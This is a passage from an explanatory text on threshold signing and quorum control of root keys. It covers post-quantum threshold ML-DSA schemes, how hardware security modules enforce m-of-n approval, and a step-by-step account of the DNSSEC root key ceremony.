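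Fireblocks, a company that safeguards digital assets, found that some libraries did not fully check the numbers another holder supplied, so a holder who supplied specially constructed ones could recover the whole key after taking part in enough signatures. Some two-party wallets also kept running after a failed signature, although the security proof assumed they would stop, and each failure gave a dishonest participant a little more information about the key. Verichains, a security firm, found libraries that had shortened a proof to save time or that encoded different inputs in the same way. In each case, one compromised participant could obtain a key that was supposed to require several.

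Some of the problems came from incomplete protocol descriptions, and others from programmers who omitted steps that the security proof relied on. Ordinary testing would not have revealed most of them, because the software produced valid signatures as long as everyone was honest. Connolly and colleagues publish sample calculations for testing FROST software, but a program can reproduce them all and still lack a check that matters only when somebody cheats. A root's owner therefore needs reviewers who test how the software responds to dishonest holders.

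### Threshold signing after quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could derive the private key from a Schnorr, ECDSA or RSA public key, however many people held the shares. NIST plans to disallow its standard signature methods with this weakness by 2035 (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). A root created today could still be in use then, so its owner may prefer ML-DSA, a NIST standard that researchers expect to resist quantum computers.

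An ML-DSA response has the same basic form as a Schnorr response, a nonce plus the key times a challenge. But the nonce and the key consist of many small numbers, so the size of a number in the response can reveal information about the key. Suppose the nonce lies between −10 and 10 and the key contributes −1, 0 or 1. A response of 11 is possible only if the key contributed 1. The signer discards any response above 9 or below −9 and tries again with a new nonce. Every remaining response is equally compatible with all three contributions.

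A single signer can do this privately, but a group has to decide whether to discard each response before anyone sees it, because the discarded responses are the ones that leak information. Researchers have proposed several solutions, which differ in how many holders they support and how many of those holders may be dishonest.

Celi, del Pino and colleagues, in *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, have each holder test their own part before revealing it. Their scheme divides the key like the scientists' padlocks rather than into Shamir's shares, because Lagrange weights would turn small numbers into large ones. In a 3-of-5 split, ten pieces add up to the key, and each piece goes to a different group of three holders. Any three holders have all ten pieces between them, but any two are missing one. The scheme, which NIST lists as Mithril, works for up to six holders and remains secure even if all but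 one of the signers are dishonest. Each signing attempt takes three rounds of messages and succeeds at least half the time.

In tests of the smallest version of ML-DSA, each holder in a 3-of-5 group needed 2.2 milliseconds of computation per signing attempt. With four signers in Taipei, Virginia and London, an attempt took about 750 milliseconds, nearly all of it network delay. Mithril's limit of six holders comes from the amount of data signing requires. With six holders, each sends at most about 1 MB per signature on average. With seven, a single attempt can take about 6 MB, and with eight about 70 MB. That much data is a problem for a web server but hardly for a root that signs four times a year, so the limit is less strict for roots. An owner can also split an existing ML-DSA key this way, though doing so weakens security somewhat.

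Quorus, which Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues (2026) presented at a NIST workshop, supports groups of up to about 64 signers. The holders jointly calculate whether to discard the response while it is still divided among them. This takes many more rounds. Celi and colleagues report an average of 23 or 79 rounds for five signers, depending on how much data the signers exchange, plus preparation beforehand. Quorus also requires an honest majority, which matters more for a root. To withstand two dishonest signers, it needs five people to sign, while Mithril needs three. Celi and colleagues found no open implementation of Quorus when they compared the two, but its designers have since described C++ code for the signing phase in their *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*.

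A third design seemed to combine the advantages of both. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) offers one round of signing with trusted hardware, or two rounds with an honest majority, for any number of holders. It does this by moving part of the discard test to a preparation stage. In July 2026, *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) showed that, in the version without trusted hardware, an eavesdropper could recover the key from the messages that holders broadcast when they created it. That version used a form of Feldman's check, which is safe only if nobody can undo the disguise on the published numbers. In TALUS, anyone could undo it by solving ordinary linear equations. Niot also found that both versions leaked a little about the key in every signature, because they omitted a test that ML-DSA uses to hide part of the key. He estimated that a few hundred million signatures would reveal the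 key.

Kao and Chang have since revised the design to require the owner to replace the key after about 16,000 signatures. They acknowledge that their security estimate at this limit depends partly on a model they have not proved. A signing root would take centuries to reach the limit, but a busy working key could reach it within an hour. The episode resembles the ECDSA flaws of 2023, except that here the error was in the published design and outsiders found it before wide deployment. Niot is also one of Mithril's designers, so he has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can check the algebra.

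Some developers are also trying to restore accountability. *Introducing Pebble* (Lapiha, 2026) describes a threshold ML-DSA design from Silence Laboratories with an extension that binds the quorum's identity to a standard signature. If this works as described, an owner could record who signed without changing the verifiers. So far the claim comes from the company that developed the design.

NIST is collecting such designs for public analysis. Its call requires threshold signatures for any method NIST already specifies to pass ordinary verification. By the end of its third round of preview talks in October 2026, NIST had published 60 preliminary descriptions of threshold schemes and related tools, including FROST, Mithril, Quorus and a revised TALUS. Brandão and Peralta expected complete submissions by 19 October 2026 and a first report in about 2027, but NIST later said it would confirm the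 submission deadlines only after the talks. The call is meant to gather reference material and may lead to recommendations, so a standard for threshold ML-DSA is probably years away.

An owner who needs a post-quantum root before then has two more mature options. If the verifiers can require a minimum number of valid signatures, several holders can each sign with their own ordinary ML-DSA key. If the verifiers accept only one signature, the owner can keep the whole key in an HSM that signs only when a quorum is present.

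## How hardware security modules enforce a quorum

Makers of hardware security modules (HSMs) use "m of n" for two mechanisms. Some HSMs cannot read the signing key until enough smartcards have supplied their pieces of a secret. Others always contain the whole key, and their firmware, the software built into the device, blocks its use until enough people have presented credentials. In daily use the two look the same, because the device signs once enough people insert their cards. The difference matters if somebody steals the device or tampers with its firmware.

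### Splitting a wrapping key

A wrapping key encrypts another key. Suppose an HSM must protect the toy RSA key 7. It generates a random wrapping key, 42, adds it to the signing key to get 49, and writes 49 to an ordinary disk. It then splits 42 among five smartcards with Shamir's scheme and erases both keys from its memory. When three holders insert their cards, the device recovers 42, subtracts it from 49 and can sign with 7. Real devices use a cipher such as AES instead of addition, but the steps are the same.

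Two cards reveal nothing about 42, and therefore nothing about 7. A thief who takes the device while it is switched off gets neither number and still needs three cards. Malicious firmware can't reach the key until an honest quorum inserts its cards, but the firmware can then keep a copy, like the altered cheque machine in Shamir's example.

### Counting credentials

An HSM that counts credentials stores the whole key. Each holder has a separate card or password, and the firmware checks how many holders have logged in. If three credentials are required, only this check stops someone with two from using the key on a working device. A thief who takes the device has the key and only has to defeat the tamper protection to extract it. Malicious firmware can skip the count and sign without any credentials.

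Thales documents a design between the two for its Luna HSMs. According to Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, the HSM generates a login secret for each role and can split it among up to 16 small USB devices called PED keys. Holders plug these into a separate keypad, so nobody types a password on a computer that might record it. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* adds that the HSM checks that each piece belongs to the right secret and isn't a duplicate. The firmware then combines the pieces and lets the role log in.

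A group with fewer PED keys than the quorum requires cannot rebuild the login secret. But if the firmware only compares the secret with a stored value, altered firmware could skip the comparison. If the device also needs the secret to decrypt its stored keys, altered firmware could not decrypt them until a quorum supplied the secret. Thales describes the secrets as login credentials, which does not show whether the device also uses them for decryption, so it is worth asking Thales before buying.

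| What the attacker has | Split wrapping key | Counted credentials | Joint signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| m−1 cards or shares | Nothing | Nothing, if the firmware works correctly | Nothing |
| One stolen device, switched off | At most an encrypted key | The whole key, behind tamper protection | One share, behind tamper protection |
| Malicious firmware in one device | The whole key, after a quorum has used it | The whole key, immediately | One share |

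Joint signing, as in FROST, does best in the last row because no device ever contains the whole key. The advantage disappears if all the holders use the same model of device and install the same malicious update.

### The life of a key in an nShield device

Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026) documents a split wrapping key from creation to replacement. "Security World" is Entrust's name for a group of HSMs and smartcards that depend on one master key.

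**Initialization.** The owner puts the HSM in a setup mode that erases the device and generates the master key. The HSM stores this key in its permanent memory and makes an encrypted recovery copy that only a quorum of administrator cards can unlock. A set can have up to 64 administrator cards, and the owner decides how many each operation requires. Most security options are fixed after initialization.

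The owner inserts blank cards one by one and can give each a passphrase. To protect a signing key, the owner also creates a set of operator cards, for example with a 3-of-5 threshold. The HSM encrypts the signing key under keys split among these cards, and an ordinary computer stores the encrypted file. Operator cards work only in an HSM from the same Security World, so a thief needs three cards, the encrypted file and one of the owner's HSMs.

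Operator cards are optional, because Entrust also offers "module-protected" keys, which the right application can use without a card or passphrase on any server with the right HSM. This suits a web server that has to restart unattended, but a thief who takes the server and its HSM together can use the key. An owner can therefore say truthfully that a quorum administers the HSM even though nobody has to approve a signature.

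Three operators insert their cards in turn, and the HSM loads the signing key. With a standard card set, the first two operators can then take their cards and leave, but the last card has to stay in the reader, and the HSM drops the key when somebody removes that card. With what Entrust calls a persistent set, all three can take their cards and leave, and the key stays loaded until the application disconnects, a time limit expires, somebody clears the device or the power fails. Thales' equivalent lets applications log in with a secondary password once a quorum has activated the device, and an optional setting preserves this state through a power cut of up to two hours.

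In these arrangements the quorum approves loading the key, and one approval may cover thousands of signatures. While the key is loaded, whoever controls the connected application can submit messages that the holders never see. Entrust warns that its system can check whether a user may use a key but not whether the message is accurate.

The owner backs up the encrypted files on normal backup tapes. Entrust considers the theft of these files harmless because they are useless without the master key in the HSM and the administrator cards. But a thief with the files and a quorum of administrator cards can load the master key into any nShield HSM. Unless the owner disabled recovery at the start, the thief can then transfer the signing key to new operator cards. If signing requires three of five operator cards but recovery requires two of three administrator cards, a thief who has the files needs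 only two cards.

If an operator card is lost, a quorum of administrators can authorize a new set of operator cards. Losing an administrator card is more urgent, and Entrust tells owners to replace the whole set immediately. A quorum of the remaining administrator cards unlocks the recovery copy. The HSM then encrypts that copy under a new secret and splits the secret among blank cards. Afterward, the owner must copy the new file to every machine in the Security World.

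The old cards still work with old copies of the file. Somebody with a quorum of old cards and an old backup tape could re-create all the keys, and adding a recent backup could give them keys created after the replacement. The owner should therefore erase the remaining old cards immediately, so that whoever finds the lost one has only a single share, which is useless alone. Refreshing Shamir shares likewise depends on erasing the old shares. If too few administrator cards remain for a quorum, nobody can replace the set or load the master key into another device.

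The HSM can also keep a tamper-evident log, which is on by default in new Security Worlds from version 13.9. The log records when people present cards, but it records each use of a key only if the owner chose this when creating the key. Entrust recommends this setting for important keys that are used infrequently, such as root keys.

### Approvals in the cloud

AWS CloudHSM, a service that rents out HSMs in Amazon's data centres, counts digital signatures instead of cards. According to AWS's *registerQuorumPubKey*, which documents an older version of the management software, each approver has a private key and registers the matching public key with the HSM cluster. A user who wants to perform an operation obtains a token, a small file that represents the request, and collects the approvers' signatures on it. The cluster checks the signatures against the registered keys and allows the operation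 once it has enough valid ones.

AWS's *The quorum category in CloudHSM CLI* separates two uses of quorum approval. One covers administrative tasks, such as creating users and changing passwords, and the other covers operations on a particular key, including signing with it, sharing it with other users and exporting it in encrypted form. A single user can still sign if the customer sets up only the administrative quorum. The customer sets the number of approvals a key requires when creating or importing it, and this number cannot exceed the number of users with access to the key.

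An administrator who wants to change the required number of administrative approvals needs signatures from other administrators. To avoid a lockout, AWS recommends having at least two more administrators than the minimum.

The approvals work like the multiple signatures on a TUF root file, except that the HSM verifies them. The HSM then produces one ordinary signature, so an owner can identify individual approvers without changing the software that checks the result. But the cluster contains the complete key, so the customer has to trust both its firmware and AWS's operation of the service.

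Azure Managed HSM uses a split secret to protect recovery. Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview* describes a package of recovery data called the security domain. The customer supplies at least three public keys and chooses a quorum, and the service uses Shamir's scheme to encrypt the package so that only a quorum of the matching private keys can decrypt it. Microsoft says in *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* that it cannot recover a customer's HSMs without this package. A separate system of permissions controls who may use each key. A customer who wants several people to approve every signature needs another control.

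### The DNS root's two quorums

The domain name system's signing root is its Key Signing Key (KSK), which signs only the root zone's set of public keys. IANA manages this key under its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). One quorum activates the hardware security module (HSM), and another recovers the key that protects the backups. The members of both quorums come from outside the organizations that run the root.

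IANA keeps keys in two makes of HSM, the older Keyper and the Thales Luna, which it added to the policy in March 2024. Each make has its own hierarchy.

| | Keyper | Thales Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials needed to activate the HSM | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| What protects copies of the KSK | Storage Master Key | Domain Key and Crypto Officer Key |
| What the recovery shares restore | Storage Master Key, with 5 of 7 | Domain Key, with 5 of 7 |
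| What carries the copies | Smartcards | Backup HSMs |
| Copies for each facility | Two | Two |

In the Keyper design, the HSM encrypts the KSK under a wrapping key, the Storage Master Key, and writes the result to smartcards. It also splits the Storage Master Key into seven shares for the Recovery Key Share Holders, so that no person or organization ever has all of it. Anyone with five shares and one of these smartcards has everything needed to decrypt the KSK without the help of any Crypto Officer. The shares and smartcards must therefore be kept apart, so the holders keep the shares and the smartcards stay in the safe with the HSM.

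Luna devices copy keys by "cloning", in which one HSM sends an encrypted key directly to another. The Domain Key defines the group of devices that can exchange keys this way. The copy is stored inside another tamper-resistant device instead of on a smartcard. According to Thales, restoring a backup requires both the domain credential and the Crypto Officer credential, so five recovery shares alone would not be enough. The drawback is that restoration depends on two sets of holders.

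The activation quorum relies on possession of the credentials. IANA's published policy sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard, so a thief with three cards would not have to guess a PIN. IANA also requires enough Crypto Officers to stay for as long as the HSM is active. This closes the gap in devices that let holders leave after activation, but it is a procedural rule, so someone has to check that the people in the room follow it.

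### Moving the backups

A new KSK has to reach every facility before IANA can use it. At the ceremony, staff put the smartcards or backup HSMs in tamper-evident bags, which they sign, label and seal. Employees with a trusted role then carry the bags to the other facility. If anyone loses track of a bag on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Discarding the key at that stage doesn't disrupt validation, because no verifier relies on it yet.

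IANA can also use temporary shares of the Storage Master Key or Domain Key to install a new KSK at the other site. Several people must carry the shares so that no single courier can reassemble the key. IANA must destroy the shares before the KSK goes into use. After that, the KSK may not leave the secure facilities in any form.

### What the certification levels test

IANA's policy accepts an HSM certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the US government's older standard for cryptographic devices, or at level 3 of its successor, FIPS 140-3. It also accepts a device still under review for FIPS 140-3. Accredited laboratories test each device in several areas, including physical security, authentication and key management, and its lowest result determines its overall level.

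At level 2, tampering must leave visible traces. At level 3, the device must also erase its unprotected secrets when somebody opens the cover, and it must identify individual users instead of only their roles. Level 4 requires it to detect penetration from any direction and to protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers can use to make a chip malfunction. FIPS 140-3 extended part of the temperature and voltage requirement to level 3, where a device now needs either protection against such conditions or tests showing that they do not compromise it.

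The newer Luna devices can therefore qualify at a lower level of physical protection than the Keypers. The difference matters most if a thief can spend weeks drilling into the device in a laboratory, and less if the device is kept in a guarded room, the operator would notice a theft quickly, and the verifiers could switch to another key. The policy also accepts "historical" FIPS 140-2 certificates, which NIST no longer recommends for new purchases. Otherwise, IANA could have to retire a working device, and the root key inside it, because its certificate was too old.

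No FIPS level requires a quorum for signing. In an nShield Security World at the default level 2 setting, users can create keys without any authorization. The level 3 setting forbids exporting private keys in readable form and requires a card to create keys, but one card is enough. An owner who wants three people to approve a signature has to configure that separately, regardless of the module's certified FIPS level.

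### Who can change the firmware

An HSM's security certification applies to particular versions of its hardware and firmware. When the maker fixes a fault, the owner may have to choose between the certified version and the corrected one. HSMs generally accept only firmware signed by the maker, so the security of every customer's key depends on the maker's own signing root.

The owner still decides when to install an update. Thales' *Best Practices* assigns this task to the HSM Security Officer, a different role from the one that uses the keys. Thales lets owners split this officer's credential too. If an owner splits the signing credential among five people but gives the Security Officer's credential to one person, that person can change the software that enforces the signing quorum, though only to a version the maker has signed.

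Entrust's nShield devices also require a quorum of administrators to reload the master key after a firmware upgrade, so a thief who installs his own firmware on a stolen device does not get a working Security World. But the device cannot prove to the administrators that its new firmware is trustworthy. When they insert their cards, they give it the master key whether or not anyone has checked which version is installed.

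Buying devices from two makers does not by itself protect a key from a fault in one make. IANA's policy is to distribute Keyper keys on smartcards and Luna keys between Luna devices, so each KSK depends entirely on the make that created it. A fault in either make could expose a whole key. With joint signing, an owner could give each share to a device from a different maker, and a fault in one would expose only that share. In practice, the devices would all have to support the same signing protocol.

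### Apple's destroyed cards

Apple reports that it destroyed the administrator cards for the HSMs that protect copies of its users' saved passwords, so no quorum can change the firmware.

Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain* describes a cluster of hardware security modules (HSMs) that protects an encrypted record of a user's passwords. A user who has lost all their devices can recover the passwords by proving to the cluster that they know their security code. Each HSM independently checks that the user has not made too many attempts, and the cluster releases the record only if a majority agree. The cluster destroys the record after the tenth failed attempt.

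The limit on guesses is essential because people choose short codes. If a code has six random digits, ten guesses have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, but anyone who could remove the limit could try all one million codes. Under an ordinary quorum, a court order or a few corrupt employees might be enough to remove it. Apple says that with the cards gone, any attempt to change the firmware or reach the private key makes the cluster delete that key.

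Destroying the cards also prevents Apple from correcting mistakes in the firmware. A flaw in the ten-attempt rule would remain for as long as the cluster is in service. If a false alarm makes the HSMs delete the key, every record they protect is lost. Outsiders must also rely on Apple's statement that it destroyed all the cards, and destroying them does not stop Apple from building another cluster with different rules for future records.

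Apple can accept these losses because most of its users still have their passwords on a phone or computer. When a cluster deletes its key, Apple notifies the affected users, who can enrol again. But if an HSM deleted the only copy of a signing root's key, or became obsolete and nobody could move the key out of it, the root's owner would have to install a new trust anchor in every verifier.

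## The DNSSEC root key ceremony, step by step

The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let computers detect forged answers from the domain name system. When someone visits a website, a server called a resolver looks up the site's network address. An attacker who gives the resolver a false answer can send the visitor to a different machine. To prevent this, the operator of each zone, such as .org or the root above it, signs the zone's records, and the resolver checks the signatures. Signatures in the root zone authenticate .org's key, and signatures in .org authenticate the keys of the domains beneath it. Resolvers start from the root's own public key, the trust anchor. DNSSEC does not hide what people look up, and according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), it cannot show which legal entity is behind a domain name.

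### One key for the records, another for the keys

Signing the root zone requires two private keys. Verisign, the company that edits and distributes the root zone, signs the zone's records with the Zone Signing Key (ZSK) and replaces that key every quarter. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) keeps the Key Signing Key (KSK) and uses it to sign the list of valid public keys. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates domain names, and carries out the work known as IANA.

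As in other systems that separate a root key from a working key, the KSK can stay offline between ceremonies, and Verisign can change the ZSK without anyone having to update a resolver.

Nobody who shares control of the KSK may also share control of the ZSK. A Verisign employee who wanted resolvers to accept a false ZSK would need PTI's KSK to certify it. The protection is weaker in the other direction, because anyone who controlled the KSK could create and certify their own ZSK.

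IANA's policy allows the KSK to sign only the root's key set and, as proof of possession of the private key, its own public key. Each signature may be valid for at most 21 days and must expire within 180 days of the ceremony.

These limits fit a quarterly timetable. IANA divides each quarter into nine slots of ten days and extends the last slot to cover any remaining days. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes Verisign's request as a file with nine bundles of keys, one for each slot. The first and last bundles contain two ZSKs, so that resolvers see a new key before Verisign starts using it and can still check older signatures after the change. IANA signed the keys for the last quarter of 2026 on 12 August. The ninth slot of that quarter begins on 20 December, and a 21-day signature starting that day expires on 10 January, 151 days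 after the ceremony.

The short validity period limits the damage if a thief steals the ZSK. Verisign can switch to a new key, but the thief can keep sending resolvers the old key set, which still lists the stolen key, until its signature expires. With only the current signature, the thief can do this for at most three weeks. A thief who has also copied the signatures for the rest of the quarter can continue until the last of them expires, so the 180-day limit is also needed.

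IANA may sign for later quarters in advance only if a disaster threatens future ceremonies, Verisign consents, and senior executives on both sides approve. It must then keep the extra signatures secure and withhold them from Verisign until they fall within the 180 days.

### The rooms and the people

IANA keeps the KSK at two facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California, and the ceremonies alternate between them. Each site has seven tiers of physical security. The first three are the areas leading to the ceremony room, which is tier 4. Tier 5 is the safe room, a cage that people can enter only from the ceremony room. It contains two safes, which form tier 6. The equipment safe holds the hardware security modules (HSMs), and the credentials safe holds deposit boxes. The HSMs and the boxes are tier 7. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room or the safe room at any time.

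IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) gives each role a different part of the access. A later edition, *KSK Key Management Procedure v3.7*, keeps the same roles.

| Role | What the person holds or does | Number per facility | Minimum for a signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | Runs the ceremony and holds the guard key for all the deposit boxes | At least 2 | 1 |
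| Internal Witness | Watches and attests that the team followed the procedure | At least 2 | 2 |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | Knows the combination of the equipment safe | 2 | 1 |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | Knows the combination of the credentials safe | 2 | 1 |
| System Administrator | Deals with equipment faults | At least 2 | 1 |
| Crypto Officer | Holds the tenant key to one deposit box | 7 | 3 |
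| Recovery Key Share Holder | Keeps one recovery share elsewhere | 7, shared by both | 0 |

The administrator and a witness can reach the safes together, but they need the safe controllers, who know the combinations, to open them. The controllers cannot reach the safes without an escort. No one may control both safes, and IANA changes a safe's combination when its controller leaves.

External witnesses, including auditors, and other staff may also attend. They have no keys or codes, and someone must escort them throughout.

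The Crypto Officers come from the Internet's technical community and cannot be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Each officer serves only one facility, and no contract obliges them to attend. Their credentials stay at the facility, each in a sealed bag inside a deposit box that opens only with both the officer's tenant key and the administrator's guard key. Someone who stole an officer's key would still have to get into the facility and open the safe that holds the boxes.

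Recovery Key Share Holders are outsiders too, but they take the actual smartcards away and keep them in bank deposit boxes or similar places. They must prove each year that they still have the cards. They take no part in ordinary signings.

### The seven people who control the Internet

Each of the two facilities has seven Crypto Officers, and another seven people hold recovery shares, which makes 21 outsiders. Three officers are enough for a ceremony, but they can do nothing without the staff. The popular story that seven people hold the keys to the Internet probably takes its number from these groups of seven.

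IANA requires at least seven trusted people to reach and activate an HSM: the administrator, a witness, two safe controllers and three Crypto Officers. All but the Crypto Officers are insiders. A signing normally takes at least nine people, because IANA also asks for a second witness and a system administrator.

These people do not control the Internet either. They cannot read traffic, switch off a website or decide which records go into the root zone. If they conspired, they could certify a false ZSK, but they would still have to get forged records to the resolvers they wanted to deceive. They could also do harm by staying away, because the signatures would eventually expire and resolvers that check them would start rejecting answers.

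IANA says it chose these combinations so that the probability of a dishonest group is less than one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The figure is easy to check for the seven people needed to activate an HSM:

- The administrator and the witness are each dishonest with probability 0.05.
- At least one of the two controllers for a given safe is dishonest with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.
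- At least three of the seven Crypto Officers are dishonest with probability 0.0038.

The product is 0.05² × 0.0975² × 0.0038, or about 1 in 11 million.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that each person would decide independently whether to collude. The administrator, witness and controllers are ICANN or PTI personnel, so one corrupt manager could pressure them all at once. If they all cooperated, the Crypto Officers would be the only remaining obstacle in this calculation, and the probability would rise to about 1 in 270. It therefore matters that the officers work for neither organization. The 5% is also an assumption rather than a measurement, and a government or criminal group that set out to recruit officers could have a better chance than the calculation suggests.

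### Ceremony 62

Foley (2026), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced on 31 March 2026 that the next ceremony in El Segundo would take place on 12 August, with the following day in reserve. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), the team had to sign the key sets for the last quarter of the year and destroy two HSMs, 5W and 6W. IANA's procedure sets out the steps, and the names of the published log files show when some of them took place.

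Before the ceremony, Verisign sends IANA its signing request, and IANA's staff calculate the file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character fingerprint. They confirm the hash with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a phone call, so that an attacker who had replaced the file in transit would also have to fake that confirmation.

Staff then escort the participants into the ceremony room. In ICANN's script for the root's seventh ceremony, in 2011, for example, everyone signs the room's log and hears the evacuation instructions. A witness writes down the time from a wall clock that everyone can see, and all later entries follow that clock. Each step has a space for initials and a time, so outsiders can compare the completed script with the video.

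The administrator and a witness then take the second safe controller and the Crypto Officers into the cage. The controller opens the credentials safe. Each officer turns a tenant key while the administrator turns the guard key, then removes the bag from the box. The first safe controller opens the equipment safe, and the team carries the HSM and other equipment out to the ceremony room.

The bags are tamper-evident, so opening one leaves visible damage, and each has a serial number. The team inspects the seal and compares the number with the one recorded when the bag was last sealed. Because IANA publishes those records, viewers can make the same comparison.

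This check covers the time when no outsider is watching. IANA allows an administrator, a witness, a safe controller and a system administrator to maintain equipment without a Crypto Officer present. For example, the team opened both safes for maintenance the day before the April 2026 ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) provides separate scripts and camera footage for that work. If someone removed an HSM from its bag without recording it, the damaged seal or a new serial number would reveal this at the next ceremony. To hide the removal, they would have to reseal the bag without a trace or forge the bag, its number and its signatures.

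The team starts a signing computer that has no network connection. IANA publishes the computer's operating system and its hash, so programmers can inspect the software and confirm they have the right copy. The Crypto Officers' credentials then go into the HSM one at a time, and the third activates it. In ceremony 62, the log for HSM 7W began at 21:12 UTC, 72 minutes after the scheduled start.

The team loads Verisign's request from portable media, and the software checks it. Each key set in the request carries a signature made with the current ZSK, which proves that the sender has the private half of that key. An impostor could pass this check by signing a false request with their own key, so the software also looks for a cryptographic link to the previous request.

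IANA allows two ways to complete the check. The software can confirm the link to the previous request, or a Verisign representative whom the participants know can read the hash aloud, in person or by speakerphone. The participants compare it with the hash in front of them. Reading it aloud is slower, but it gives them evidence that does not come only from the signing computer.

After the check, the HSM signs. The signing logs from ceremony 62 are timestamped from 22:01 to 22:17 UTC, so the team started all the runs within 16 minutes, after two hours of preparation. A normal quarter needs one run, but this ceremony had four. The root was due to change to a new KSK on 11 October 2026, as CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains. One run produced signatures for going ahead with the change, and the others for postponing it or backing out. The operators could then respond to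 a problem without calling everyone back to California.

The team copies the signed response to portable media and deactivates the HSM. Under IANA's procedure, the team retires an old HSM by erasing it, triggering its tamper response and verifying that it has reset. The team may then physically destroy it. IANA published a certificate stating that the critical components of HSMs 5W and 6W had been destroyed. Until it is erased, a retired HSM may contain a copy of the root key, so it needs the same protection as a working one.

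Before anyone leaves, the team seals the remaining equipment and the credentials in signed bags and returns them to the safes. IANA then delivers the response to Verisign, which can publish the root's signed key sets for the whole quarter without further access to the KSK. IANA stores copies of the records off-site and publishes the annotated script, the logs and the footage from three audit cameras.

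### A PIN that everyone knows

The Crypto Officers' PIN, 11223344, is published. A bank card needs a secret PIN because people carry the card around and the PIN protects it after a theft. A Crypto Officer's card stays in a sealed bag, in a box with two locks, in a safe whose combination the officer does not know. It is useless without two more cards and an HSM, which is in the other safe. Anyone who has all of these has already defeated the controls that IANA relies on.

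A secret PIN would also create a new way to lose access. Each facility normally hosts only two ceremonies a year, and not every officer attends each one, so an officer could easily forget the PIN. If an officer died, their card would be useless even though it was still in its box.

However, because the PIN, 11223344, is public, corrupt staff who forced open three deposit boxes would have everything they needed to activate the HSM. If the PINs were secret, they would also need help from three officers or a way around the PIN check. The outside officers' metal keys therefore don't make misuse by staff physically impossible, but they make it hard to hide, because the next officer to arrive would see the forced box and torn bag. IANA does force boxes open when an officer's key is unavailable, but only in a recorded ceremony with a witness.

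Visible damage is less useful than a barrier against an attacker who needs only one signature and does not mind being caught. It is more useful against someone who wants to copy the key and keep using it, because IANA could start replacing the key once it found the damage.

### What the audience can check

The first root ceremony took place in Culpeper on 16 June 2010. CircleID's *First DNSSEC Key Ceremony for the Root Zone Held Today* (2010) describes the ceremony's goal as public trust that people carry out the procedures correctly and store the private key securely. The recordings are much better evidence of correct procedure than of secure storage.

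Anyone may watch the ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* invites the public to attend, though the room has space for only a few observers, and recommends that viewers read the draft script first. Viewers who have read it can notice if the team skips a step or if a bag has the wrong number. Anyone can also query the domain name system for the root's current key set and check its signatures. To fake the whole event, the staff would have to deceive or recruit the officers and visitors in the room and produce matching logs and footage.

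A camera cannot show what happens inside the HSM. If the device's random number generator was faulty when it created the KSK, an attacker might be able to work out the private key without visiting either facility, and every ceremony would look normal. In 2017, researchers showed that a widely used family of certified Infineon security chips had generated RSA private keys that an attacker could feasibly derive from the public keys. A manufacturer could also build in such a fault deliberately, and people watching the ceremony would not be able to see it.

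The signature algorithm affects how much a malicious HSM could leak. With the form of RSA that the root uses, each message has exactly one valid signature under a given key, so an HSM cannot hide information in a valid signature. With ECDSA, the device chooses a nonce for every signature. It could choose nonces that reveal the key to somebody who knows the pattern, and nobody in the room could distinguish them from random ones. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) discusses a move to ECDSA, which has advantages such as shorter signatures. If the root adopts ECDSA, the public will also have to trust the HSM to choose its nonces safely.

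The same proposal cites a study that stressed the importance of having HSMs from different makers. If IANA discovers a fault in one make, having another helps it replace the key, but cannot protect a key that the faulty device has already exposed.

The audience also has to trust that no secret copy of the key exists. The logs can show how many backups the team made during a ceremony and where it put them, but not whether a thief copied the key by some unknown route. Microsoft's customers faced the same difficulty in 2023. The root's operators have far better records than Microsoft did, so they could rule out many more explanations for a suspicious signature, provided someone noticed it.

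### Sixteen clean audits

Auditors can examine records that the public cannot, such as staff background checks and access logs from the months between ceremonies. IANA's *KSK Document Management Procedure v3.7* (2025) refers to an annual third-party audit under Service Organization Control 3 (SOC 3), an accounting framework in which an independent firm tests an organization's controls and publishes a short report. Auditors are not allowed to take part in the shared control of either root key.

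IANA (2026) reports that the audit for the period ending 30 November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row without exceptions. An audit exception means that a control did not work as the organization had described it. IANA also uses "exception" for unplanned events during ceremonies, such as a failed card or a safe that will not open. An audit can therefore have no exceptions even if a ceremony had one, provided that staff recorded the problem and handled it according to the rules.

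Sixteen clean audits are good evidence that the staff follow their procedures, especially since the published footage would make it embarrassing for an auditor to overlook an obvious lapse. They are weaker evidence that the procedures are sufficient. An auditor checks that three Crypto Officers were present, but not whether three is the right number, and nobody dismantles the HSM to look for a hidden fault. An audit would also miss a theft that left no trace.

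### Web certificate authorities

NLnet Labs' *Supporting DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* notes that many operators of top-level domains hold similar ceremonies, because an HSM with no network connection can only sign new key sets that people bring to it. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for the keys of secure websites, also hold ceremonies to create their root keys.

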